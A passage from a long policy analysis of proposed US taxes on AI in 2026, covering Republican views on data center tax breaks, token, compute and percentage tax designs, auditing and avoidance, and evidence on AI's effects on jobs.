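A tax's base determines which kind it causes. A tax on tokens sold to American customers would raise the price for an insurer in Ohio but not for one in France that buys the same American model. A tax on chips in American data centers would make the model more expensive to build, wherever the company sells it. Rounds's argument is therefore stronger against a compute tax than against a token tax on domestic sales. A token tax would still take some of the money that developers spend on their next models, but Rounds didn't estimate how much a tax of 2% or 3% would slow progress.

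President Donald Trump defended data centers on 31 August but didn't mention a tax on AI. He wrote that communities that refuse them will end up "backwards and poor", while those that accept them will have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". He added that China "could not be happier" with the opposition to them. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) also quotes a July post in which Trump attacked New York's governor for halting construction. He wrote then that "Both the Taxes and the Jobs amount to LIQUID GOLD" and said that data centers must pay for their own water and power.

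Trump's promise of lower taxes is plausible in some places. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, collects so much tax on their equipment that it has repeatedly cut the property tax rate for homeowners. But a data center can't fund tax cuts for others if the government exempts it from most taxes. In Ohio, the exemptions cost $1.4 billion more in 2025 than taxpayers had been told, according to News From The States' *Ohio US Senator calls to end data center subsidies* (2026). The same report says data centers employ relatively few people once built. Republicans who believe in the "liquid gold" therefore have a good reason to oppose the exemptions.

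### Hawley, and the silence in Congress

Around the beginning of September, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC said he was "not hearing anything" from Republicans about taxing AI. Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that Kumar expected Trump's post to make them "think twice" about starting. The post can't fully explain their hesitation, because Roll Call had already found Republicans cautious two months earlier.

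Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri came closest to endorsing an AI tax. When Roll Call asked him in June about the push to tax AI companies, he called it "not bad". He then talked about guardrails, giving working people a say in how companies adopt AI, and protecting towns from higher electricity prices. He didn't specify a rate or a tax base, and his friendly comment on other people's proposals does not make him a sponsor of one.

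Hawley's own legislation would impose costs on data centers without taxing them. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power sources, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026). A power plant could easily cost a company more than a modest excise tax. But that money would go toward generating equipment, so the government would have no new revenue to spend on people who lose their jobs.

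Other Republicans accepted such costs. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Ohio Senator Jon Husted's bill would have made technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure that data centers need. Trump said he would have signed it, but Democrats blocked it.

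Rounds's warning also applies to these costs, because an expensive power plant can slow AI development as much as a tax can. Republicans could still defend the requirement as making companies pay for what they use, an argument that is harder to make for a tax meant to help people who lose their jobs.

Kumar told Leddy that "more populist Republicans" such as Hawley and Moreno were "more open to the idea of raising corporate taxes as well". This was an adviser's impression of the two senators, and it concerned a tax on all corporate profits, not just those of AI companies. Raising the 21% rate by one percentage point would probably bring in over $10 billion a year, about as much as Mark Cuban expected from his token tax.

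Hawley and Moreno were not up for election in 2026, because both won six-year terms in 2024, but Rounds's seat was. Hawley was at odds with the president. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarized a Politico report that his "populist push" against AI was exposing a split in the party. The party as a whole was much friendlier to the industry. Newsweek rated members of Congress on data centers from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 while Democrats averaged 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The score measures support for data centers, not views on tax, so it would not identify Republicans who supported data centers but wanted them taxed more.

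Republicans seem to have stayed silent on token and compute taxes through the election. In the week after the vote, Hawley urged Republican senators to act on a data center moratorium before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) mentions Roger Marshall of Kansas, who had criticized data centers' tax breaks and backed local moratoriums, but it mentions no Republican plan to tax AI. An obscure bill could have escaped attention, though one from Hawley probably wouldn't have.

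A moratorium is harsher than any of the taxes under discussion because it stops construction instead of making it more expensive, and it raises no money. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a legitimate problem but a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". He preferred making developers pay the extra costs they impose on the electricity system.

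### Moreno's tax on tax breaks

Moreno proposed his tax on 3 September, three days after Trump's post. He told an energy conference in Columbus that he would probably introduce a bill to tax data centers on 100% of any tax incentive they receive from a state or local government. He said the public had heard that data centers would take its water, raise its electricity prices, eventually put people out of work and receive taxpayers' money as well, which he called "the worst sales pitch in the history of sales pitches". His proposal addressed the use of taxpayers' money but not the job losses.

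An earlier dispute in Ohio shows how Moreno's plan might work. The state gave Ark Data Centers a ten-year, 50% sales tax exemption, worth $4.5 million, on a $136 million expansion. *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Staver, 2026) reports that the project was expected to create ten full-time jobs, so the exemption cost $450,000 per job. Moreno called it "a sweetheart deal for Wall Street". Under his plan, Ark would save $4.5 million in Ohio sales tax but owe the same amount to the US Treasury.

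Ohio would then be giving up $4.5 million of its own revenue to the federal government, so it would have no reason to offer the exemption. If no state offered one, Moreno's tax, unlike Ron Wyden's, would collect nothing, and the data centers would pay ordinary state taxes instead.

Much of the tax's effect would depend on details Moreno had not settled. Businesses can usually deduct state sales tax on equipment from their federal taxable profit, so a company that pays less sales tax has a smaller deduction. At the 21% corporate rate, a $4.5 million exemption would add about $945,000 to a profitable company's federal income tax. If the company couldn't deduct Moreno's tax, accepting the exemption would leave it worse off than refusing it.

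Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that campaigns against tax increases, attacked the plan at once. Its best question was what counts as an incentive. Many states exempt machinery and equipment that businesses buy, to avoid taxing a product twice, and a factory may get the same exemption as a data center. Moreno would have to distinguish these general rules from special favors. The group also asked who would calculate the value of each state's tax breaks, and predicted endless litigation. But it wrongly suggested that data centers get the same exemption any business would get on its servers. In Texas, qualifying data centers are exempt from the sales tax that most businesses pay.

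The group reminded Moreno that he had signed its Taxpayer Protection Pledge, as most Republicans in Congress have. The pledge commits signers to oppose higher income tax rates, including the rate on businesses, and any net cut in deductions and credits not offset by lower rates. Raising the corporate tax rate would break it. A token tax isn't an income tax, so a signer could argue that the wording permits one, but would still have to expect the group's opposition.

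Moreno had no bill when he announced the plan, and it is unclear whether he introduced one later. Husted, who was defending his seat in a close race, did not embrace the idea. His office did not respond when News From The States asked whether he agreed with it.

### Republicans against tax breaks in the states

State Republicans had more direct power over these tax breaks and were closer to the people complaining about them. About 75% of the data centers under construction were in predominantly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026).

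Governor Greg Abbott of Texas was the most prominent Republican candidate to oppose the tax breaks. *James Talarico echoes Greg Abbott's take on data centers with new plan* (Hallas, 2026) likened his position to that of his Democratic opponents. In Michigan, Tom Leonard, a Republican running for governor, wanted a one-year moratorium on data center construction and an end to "corporate welfare". He told Axios for *AI's populist moment* that AI would make it harder for people to find jobs and that taxpayers should never subsidize that.

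Republicans in Ohio disagreed about how far to cut incentives for data centers. In February two state representatives, Steve Demetriou and Heidi Workman, introduced a bill to prohibit tax incentives and grants for data centers, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *State Representatives Demetriou, Workman Introduce Legislation Addressing Public Costs and Community Impacts* (2026). Governor Mike DeWine, who had supported the incentives, paused new ones in May. In June a state Senate committee took up a milder bill to reduce the sales tax break from 100% to between 50% and 75%. Brian Chavez, a Republican senator, said legislators were weighing the need to keep attracting data centers.

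At Ohio's 5.75% state sales tax rate, a company buying $1 billion of servers would save about $29 million to $43 million under the June bill, instead of $57.5 million. But the smaller exemption would apply only to future projects. Amazon, Meta and Google already have agreements that cover any facility they build in the state until at least 2055, WYSU (2026) reported, so the companies best able to pay would keep the full exemption.

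A bill from Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania would require data center developers to sign a binding "community benefit agreement" or lose federal tax incentives, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). Developers that signed would pay no additional federal tax, but the agreement might require them to pay for something that benefits the town directly, such as a road or a water plant.

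### Retraining without a new tax

Republicans joined Democrats on two jobs proposals that would not tax AI companies. Husted and Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored the AI Workforce PREPARE Act with two Democrats, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and John Hickenlooper of Colorado. According to Osmonbekov, the bill would improve how the federal government tracks layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and how it forecasts automation's effects on different occupations. It would also provide for a study of a rapid retraining program for displaced workers.

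A study doesn't give anyone financial help, but the information would be useful to supporters of plans like Alex Bores's dividend or Mallory McMorrow's fee for automating jobs. The government would still have to decide when AI was a "substantial factor", and would probably rely on employers' explanations to do so.

The other proposal, from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would give employers a tax credit for teaching workers AI skills such as machine learning and prompt engineering. The credit would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year, so an employer would reach the maximum by spending about $8,300 on one employee.

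The credit would give employers a reason to train people they might otherwise replace. It would also pay some of them for courses they were already planning, since many companies want their staff to use AI. A laid-off bookkeeper would get little from it unless another company hired and trained her. The credit would also cost the government money, whereas Democrats wanted a tax partly to pay for retraining.

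Kumar, who doubts AI taxes, also doubts the retraining that both parties favor. He told Leddy that the federal government has a long record of running such programs at scale, "none of it very good", partly because local economies differ so much and people can't easily move to where the jobs are. Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, partly blames low funding. She says the US spends one-fifth of what other advanced economies spend on average on workforce programs. If she is right, Republicans would need to find considerably more money for retraining, with or without a tax on AI.

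### The smaller parties

Evidence about the smaller parties is thin and mostly indirect. Andrew Yang campaigned for an AI tax and co-founded the Forward Party in 2021, but the party generally leaves policy to its candidates, so his views don't commit it. The Libertarian Party has long called for repealing the federal income tax in its platform, so it is unlikely to welcome a new federal tax on tokens, though its position on income tax doesn't address AI. The Green Party has long supported a basic income and taxes on pollution, which are compatible with taxing data centers but don't amount to support for an AI tax.

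The Working Families Party is a progressive party that often backs Democrats. Ramzanali notes that in a June survey by its affiliate, Working Families Power, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to pay for help for workers. The survey doesn't show whether the party itself had adopted that position. The tax in the survey question was closer to McMorrow's fee than to Casar's token tax.

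## Can AI use be measured and taxed without easy avoidance?

Tom Steyer's "fraction of a cent for every unit of data" could describe very different tax rates. AI companies sell tokens by the million, and a tax of a thousandth of a cent per token comes to $10 per million. Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million is a twentieth of that, or 0.00005 cent per token. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes Mallory McMorrow's token tax in the same words as Steyer's.

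In November 2026, two of the strongest models on sale, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 per million tokens of input, the text a model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, the text it writes (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model for routine jobs, came out in September at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Customers also get a steep discount on cached input, which is recently processed text kept in storage, and for Fable it costs 20 cents per million tokens (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

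| Tokens | Price per million | Cuban's ceiling would add | A thousandth of a cent per token would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, output | $40 | 1.25% | 25% |
| Fable 5.2, input | $8 | 6.25% | 125% |
| Fable 5.2, cached input | $0.20 | 250% | 5,000% |
| GPT-6 Luna, output | $0.50 | 100% | 2,000% |
| GPT-6 Luna, input | $0.10 | 500% | 10,000% |

Cached tokens matter to a token tax because AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, often reread the same files. An agent repairing a program might read 10 million cached tokens and 1 million new ones, and write 200,000. That would cost $18 on Fable. A tax at Cuban's ceiling would add $5.60, or 31%, and a tax of a thousandth of a cent per token would add $112. If the law exempted cached tokens, the tax at Cuban's ceiling would fall to 60 cents.

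No single flat charge per token suits all these prices. Steyer would have needed a tax of 0.00012 cent per token to add 3% to the price of Fable's output, 400 times the tax needed to add 3% to the price of Luna's input.

### A flat charge or a percentage

The alternative is to charge a percentage of what the customer pays, as Dario Amodei and Gabriel Weinberg suggested. As long as prices don't change, a legislature can set the two kinds of tax to raise the same amount. Suppose a law firm buys a billion tokens a year at $10 per million, and the price then falls to $1 per million.

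| Price and use | Bill before tax | Flat tax, 50 cents per million | Percentage tax, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per million, one billion tokens | $10,000 | $500 | $500 |
| $1 per million, one billion tokens | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |
| $1 per million, ten billion tokens | $10,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

If the firm's use doesn't change, its flat tax stays at $500 while its bill falls to $1,000, so the effective rate rises from 5% to 50%. The percentage tax stays at 5%, but the revenue it raises falls by 90%. If the firm responds to the lower price by using ten times as many tokens, the percentage tax again raises $500 and the flat tax raises $5,000.

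David Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, made this objection to Cuban's plan in May. According to The AI Daily Brief, he said token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, tokens that cost $10 per million would cost 5 cents per million a year later, and Cuban's charge would be ten times their price.

A fall that steep presumably compares models of equal ability, because the price of the best models has fallen much less. Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output in June, and its successor is only 20% cheaper. Prices can also rise. Fortune reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices several-fold in August.

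Congress could lower a flat charge every year as prices fall. Revenue would then fall much as it does under a percentage charge, and officials would have to decide which of the many prices to follow. A percentage adjusts automatically, which is a good reason to prefer it. H.R. 10044 sets both of its charges as percentages, and a company pays the larger of the two.

*Position*, the March 2026 paper in which Lucas Irwin and two Oxford colleagues defend token taxes, also proposes a percentage tax, added to the customer's bill. But one of its main arguments works only for a flat charge per token. The paper compares a token tax with a compute tax in the strict sense, which is a tax on the arithmetic operations that chips perform. If a developer learns to produce 1,000 tokens with half the operations, its compute tax halves, even though those tokens replace just as much human work. Irwin and colleagues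 expect the token tax to stay the same. A flat tax would, but if competition forces the developer to pass on the savings, the price halves and so does their percentage tax.

### What a token count leaves out

Friedman also objected that tokens are a poor guide to economic value. A million tokens might be spam or a valuable legal analysis, and many have nothing to do with work. A percentage tax doesn't solve this, because a model costs the same per token whatever the customer does with it. At $8 per million tokens, a 3% tax charges the spammer and the lawyer 24 cents each. That is a serious problem if the tax is meant to measure how much labor AI replaces. It matters less if the aim is only to raise money, since a sales tax on paper doesn't depend on what people write on it either.

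AI companies also decide what counts as a token. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and different companies' tokenizers split the same text differently. According to *Token Cost Conundrums*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, Claude Opus 4.7 might turn a prompt into two or three times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 does. Under a flat tax per token, a Claude customer would then owe two or three times as much tax for the same prompt.

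Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubted that anyone could define a token firmly enough to tax it. He told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". That is a good argument against a flat charge per token, but a much weaker one against a tax on a percentage of the bill, because a company knows what it charged even if nobody agrees on how to count the tokens it sold.

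Differences between languages are harder to deal with. Friedman wrote that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English and that some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. In *The Token Tax* (2025), a study of 10 models and 16 African languages, researchers calculated that content costing $5 to $20 in English costs $10 to $40 in a language that needs twice the tokens. (Their title refers to this hidden cost, not to a government levy.)

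Better engineering may not soon close the gap in token counts between languages. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, researchers trained about 7,000 tokenizers in 97 languages. Some languages still needed far more tokens than others when the amount and content of training data and the vocabulary size were held equal. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found stark disparities among 24 tokenizers that major models use.

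Someone whose language takes twice as many tokens for the same content pays twice as much, and so owes twice the tax, whether the tax is a percentage of the price or a flat charge per token. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different languages, but companies would then have to identify the language of every request, and many requests mix two. Since most American use is probably in English or computer code, Congress might reasonably accept this unfairness, but it would be harder for a country like Nigeria or India to ignore.

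### Checking the count

An AI company could bill its customers for every token but report only half of them to the tax office. *Position* proposes a three-stage plan for catching this. The plan depends on the cloud companies that run models for developers, because they can keep their own record of what each model processes.

In the first stage, a "black-box" audit, the cloud company compares its logs with the developer's count without looking inside the model. The developer can cheat in several ways. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the developer can report the lowest count. It can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to sell. It can also misreport the long hidden reasoning that many models generate before they answer, which an outsider can't easily count.

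If the first stage fails, the developer pays tax on a norm, the average number of tokens for that kind of model. With a norm of 3,000 tokens per request, a company that reported 1,000 would pay as if it had used 3,000. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from countries such as Norway, which has long taxed oil companies on a standard price instead of the one they report. But a company whose model really gives short answers would overpay. The norms would also need continual updating as models changed, and Irwin and colleagues suggest an independent commission for this.

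The last stage is a "white-box" audit, in which the developer must show outside auditors how its system produces and counts tokens. Irwin and colleagues want to keep this audit in reserve because companies would object to revealing trade secrets. They concede that researchers have not yet made either of the first two stages work, so a government that adopted the plan today would have to start with white-box audits.

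A tax set as a percentage of sales would not need most of this machinery. If Anthropic bills a bank $1 million, both companies have a record of it, and the bank will want to deduct the cost from its taxable profit. Tax officials already know how to compare two sets of books. They would need token counts mainly when there is no bill, such as when a company gives its chatbot away or uses its own model internally. In those cases the cloud company's logs may be a weak check, because a company like Google both develops models and runs them in its own data centers.

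The tax would also be easier to audit because there would be few large taxpayers. Three providers handle about 88% of the AI use that US businesses build into their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its writer works for a developer of rival, downloadable models and presents this concentration as a risk.

Deciding which customers to tax is more contentious. *Position* proposes taxing only final consumers and exempting AI that businesses buy, but a spokesperson for Steyer told Bloomberg Government that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and not to consumers.

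Both rules would be easy to avoid. Under the paper's rule, a freelance designer who uses a chatbot for work and for planning holidays would subscribe as a business. Under Steyer's rule, a company near the threshold could reimburse its staff for personal subscriptions. H.R. 10044 doesn't have this problem because it taxes sales to businesses and individuals at the same rates.

### Moving the servers

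AI companies and their customers can also avoid a tax by moving the taxed activity. Companies can put their servers abroad, and customers can buy from a foreign provider or run a downloadable model themselves. Each of these avoids some taxes but not others.

| Tax | If the servers move abroad | If customers buy from a foreign provider | If customers run their own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax on chips in the US | Avoided | Avoided | Still due, unless small owners are exempt |
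| Data center tax on revenue or electricity | Avoided | Avoided | Due only from larger installations |
| Token or revenue tax on US-based providers | Still due | Avoided | Avoided |
| Token or revenue tax on sales to US customers | Still due | Still due, if the government can collect it | Avoided |

AI companies already charge different prices depending on where a model runs. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page listed a price of 1.1 times the normal rate for a guarantee that the model would run only in the US. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, shows the same markup. That model cost $8.80 for input and $44 for output through the US regions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, compared with $8 and $40 without that restriction.

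Customers who pay 10% extra to keep their data in the United States, perhaps for legal reasons, would be unlikely to move it abroad over a 3% tax. Other customers already let the provider choose the location. If Ron Wyden's data center tax made American servers slightly more expensive to use, the provider could send more of these customers' requests to Canada, and they might never notice.

In the short run, companies can move only so much AI work overseas, because they can't relocate finished data centers and foreign ones need spare capacity to take on the work.

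Training is the easiest AI work to move because no customer is waiting for an answer. This is a particular problem for a compute tax, whose main advantage over a token tax is that developers would owe it during training. Taxing AI where it is used wouldn't help, because a model in training has no users yet.

Taxing chips at the border wouldn't help much either. Ramzanali lists an export fee among the ways to tax AI, but the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. Most advanced AI chips also come from Taiwan and can be shipped straight from there to a data center in Malaysia.

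### Buying from abroad

Friedman argued that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones, because business customers would send their work abroad. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, made the same complaint about Cuban's plan, calling it "just a tax on American companies".

A tax based on where the provider is located would put American companies at a disadvantage and give them a reason to move abroad. *Position* instead proposes taxing tokens where customers use them. DeepSeek would then owe US tax when it sold to a bank in Ohio, and OpenAI would owe none on a sale to a bank in Paris. American companies would have no tax disadvantage in either market and would gain nothing by moving their headquarters or servers.

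Governments already collect some taxes from sellers outside their borders. A 2018 Supreme Court decision allowed US states to require out-of-state online retailers to collect their sales taxes, and the European Union charges value-added tax (VAT) on digital services from foreign companies. A large foreign AI provider that wanted American customers would probably register and pay.

A small foreign AI company might not bother to pay the tax. The government could then make the American buyer pay it, as states already do in principle when residents buy something from out of state without paying sales tax. This would work fairly well for businesses, because their accounts would show the purchase, but badly for individuals.

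Multinational companies would be harder to tax. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of AI services through its Irish subsidiary, and 60% of the employees who use them work in the US. A 3% tax based on where the services are used should raise $180,000, but the invoice is addressed to Ireland. The Treasury would need a rule for dividing the bill, perhaps by headcount, and the bank would prefer whichever rule gave the US the smallest share. Steyer would have faced the same problem in California with any company that had offices in other states.

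Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend existing VATs to digital services they don't yet cover. That would avoid having to define a token, and VATs already have rules for foreign sellers and business customers. Bloomberg Government noted that about 170 countries have a VAT. The US has no VAT, and introducing one would be far more controversial than a token tax.

How many customers would leave depends largely on the tax's design. Morales (2026) reported in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that companies were already turning to Chinese and open models in June to stretch their budgets, even without a tax. A 3% charge would add little to the savings that attracted them. A flat tax of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of Luna's output. If foreign providers escaped it, such a tax would drive customers away from American companies in the cheapest part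 of the market, where buyers care most about price.

Using a Chinese model doesn't always mean buying from a foreign company, though. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, can be downloaded, so many providers sell access to it. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was a bit smarter but kept using Kimi because it was cheaper. An American provider that hosted Kimi would owe a tax on its sales like any other seller, unless the law exempted open models, as Cuban's plan would.

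Other countries that tax AI where it is used risk retaliation from the US. When European governments taxed digital services, the taxes fell mostly on American companies, and the US threatened those governments with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, because AI companies couldn't abandon a market as large as the European Union.

### Running the model in-house

Taxing AI at the place of use doesn't work when a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because there is no sale to tax. Falconer (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that spending has been shifting gradually towards downloadable models. Much of these models' appeal is the control they offer, especially to hospitals, law firms and banks that can't send their data to an outside provider.

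Few companies would go to this trouble just to avoid a 3% tax. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $30,000, well short of an engineer's salary. One that spends $200 million would save $6 million, which might persuade a large bank that was already considering the move. Avoiding the tax this way is therefore worthwhile mainly for big employers, whose use of AI most worries the tax's supporters.

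H.R. 10044 would tax a company that deploys a downloadable model to cut workforce costs, but officials would first have to find out that the company was using the model, then determine why. A tax on electricity or chips would be easier to apply. However, Andrea Salinas's energy tax would start at one megawatt, enough to power roughly 500 of the newest AI chips, and Wyden's tax would exempt small data centers that serve a company's own staff. If the company rented its machines, Wyden's tax would fall on the cloud provider's revenue, so only a company that owned its chips would escape completely.

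*Position* acknowledges that self-hosting is a central gap in its plan. Irwin and colleagues want research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that could report how its owner uses it. According to Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, critics of Cuban's much simpler tax had already warned that it would expand government tracking, and a chip register would strengthen their case.

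Such a register would also make it fairly easy to collect a compute tax on chips inside the country. Irwin and colleagues admit that taxing operations may be easier to audit than taxing tokens, and they welcome proposals to combine the two. One version would tax sales of AI to American customers and charge for computing power only when a company runs a model for its own use. A bank could still avoid the charge by putting its chips in Toronto and letting its New York staff use them remotely. To tax this use, the government would have to treat the bank's foreign data center as a supplier and estimate a price for work that nobody had sold.

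## Would taxing AI protect workers and spread its wealth?

Supporters of AI taxes usually promised some combination of three things: slowing job losses, raising money for people who lose work, and spreading wealth that would otherwise go to a few owners. Greg Casar wanted his token tax to delay layoffs and pay for public jobs, while Tom Steyer wanted his to pay for jobs and give Californians a share of AI's profits. A tax slows job losses only if it leads employers to buy less AI, but they have to keep buying some for it to raise money. It spreads wealth only if the owners of AI companies bear the cost.

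The more a token tax protects jobs, the less it takes from the AI seller's owners on each sale. A 3% tax on the $20,000 AI service from the payroll example would be $600. If the seller adds the $600 to its price, the employer has slightly less reason to replace a worker, but the seller's owners lose only the few sales that the higher price deters. If the seller absorbs the $600 to keep its customers, its owners become poorer, but the employer's decision doesn't change.

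### Slowing AI or raising money

Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center describe a similar conflict between the first two aims. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much.

Suppose businesses spend $500 billion a year on AI, and each 1% that a tax adds to the price cuts their purchases by 2% of the original amount.

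| Tax rate | Fall in AI purchases | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | $14.1 billion |
| 25% | 50% | $62.5 billion |
| 45% | 90% | $22.5 billion |

At tax rates between 25% and 45%, the government has to choose between slowing AI and raising money. Below 25%, a higher rate does more of both, so the conflict Gordon and Patel describe is not absolute. At any given rate, however, the two goals still conflict. For example, if businesses hardly responded to price, the 3% tax would raise nearly $15 billion but barely slow automation.

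Gordon and Patel add that a compute tax on training would discourage improving models, and that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. Revenue could then fall just as better models began to replace more workers. A windfall profits tax, which applies only to unusually high profits, wouldn't discourage the use of AI, but they think it might raise no significant revenue for years.

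### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that handles payroll for about one in six American workers. Using ADP records through June 2026, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job losses linked to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

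The 19% is the gap that opened between young people's employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10% in the less exposed ones, so roughly half of the gap came from growth in the less exposed group. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, and relatively little from layoffs.

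The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps people do their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Young people did worst in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge. AI explains this pattern better than high interest rates or remote work do, and the gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

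Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI came into wide use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the full paper, also acknowledges in its abstract that the patterns are stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found more reassuring results in one such survey, the government's monthly household survey. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left school, looking at June, July and August because new graduates enter the job market then and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. In the summer of 2026, their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it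 had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job, the gap in the payroll data widens, but the household survey counts her as employed. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

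Other research is also divided. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, with data through 2024, in which employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found that employers in exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have started earlier. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a 14 October analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment.

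AI might also be lowering pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations where people used AI most, but it detected no effect on employment. The ADP study found roughly the opposite, that employment changed but base pay did not. If Edlich and Slok are right, a tax rate tied to unemployment, like Casar's, would not respond to most of the harm.

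National jobs figures don't settle how AI is affecting employment. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October (PBS News, *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns*, 2026). In November they cut 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The two November figures come from different surveys, and some people may have stopped looking for work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, Axios, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment, which would match the payroll data.

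By then some in the industry had softened their warnings. In late May Sam Altman told a conference held by an Australian bank that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely and that AI had affected jobs less than he had expected, Roll Call reported. He has an interest in easing public fears because his company would pay many of the proposed taxes. But the employment figures so far support his view.

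If AI mainly reduces hiring, much of the help candidates promised would not reach the people who can't find work because of it. Ordinary unemployment benefits depend on past earnings, so a 22-year-old who has never been hired usually can't claim them. A fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI might exclude her too. A public job of the kind Casar proposed would help her.

### What a tax would cost

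Critics mostly worried about what the country would lose by using less AI. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the Congressional Budget Office expects US labor productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035. In the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. Over a decade, growth of 1.4% a year raises output per hour by about 15%, while 3% a year raises it by about 34%. If AI could supply that difference, delaying it would mean giving up a large gain in productivity.

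How much of this a tax would put at risk depends on its rate, which ITIF doesn't specify. A 3% tax would stop only purchases that were close to breaking even. As a rule of thumb, the damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 30% tax would do about 100 times the damage of a 3% tax. ITIF's objection is therefore serious for a tax high enough to slow automation noticeably, but much weaker for the rates in Casar's bill. ITIF also argues that investment would move abroad, though that depends on where the tax falls.

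Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that a tax on computing power would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS. This objection is strongest against a strict compute tax, one charged on computing power itself. Forecasters running a weather model that replaces hardly anyone could owe more than a company that replaced a whole call center with a small chatbot, because the weather model can need far more computing power.

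Exempting uses such as medicine and education, as Bill Gates wants, would help, but officials would have to decide which uses deserve it, and every industry would have a reason to ask. Neither he nor Casar denies that a tax has drawbacks, but they think giving workers more time to adjust is worth them.

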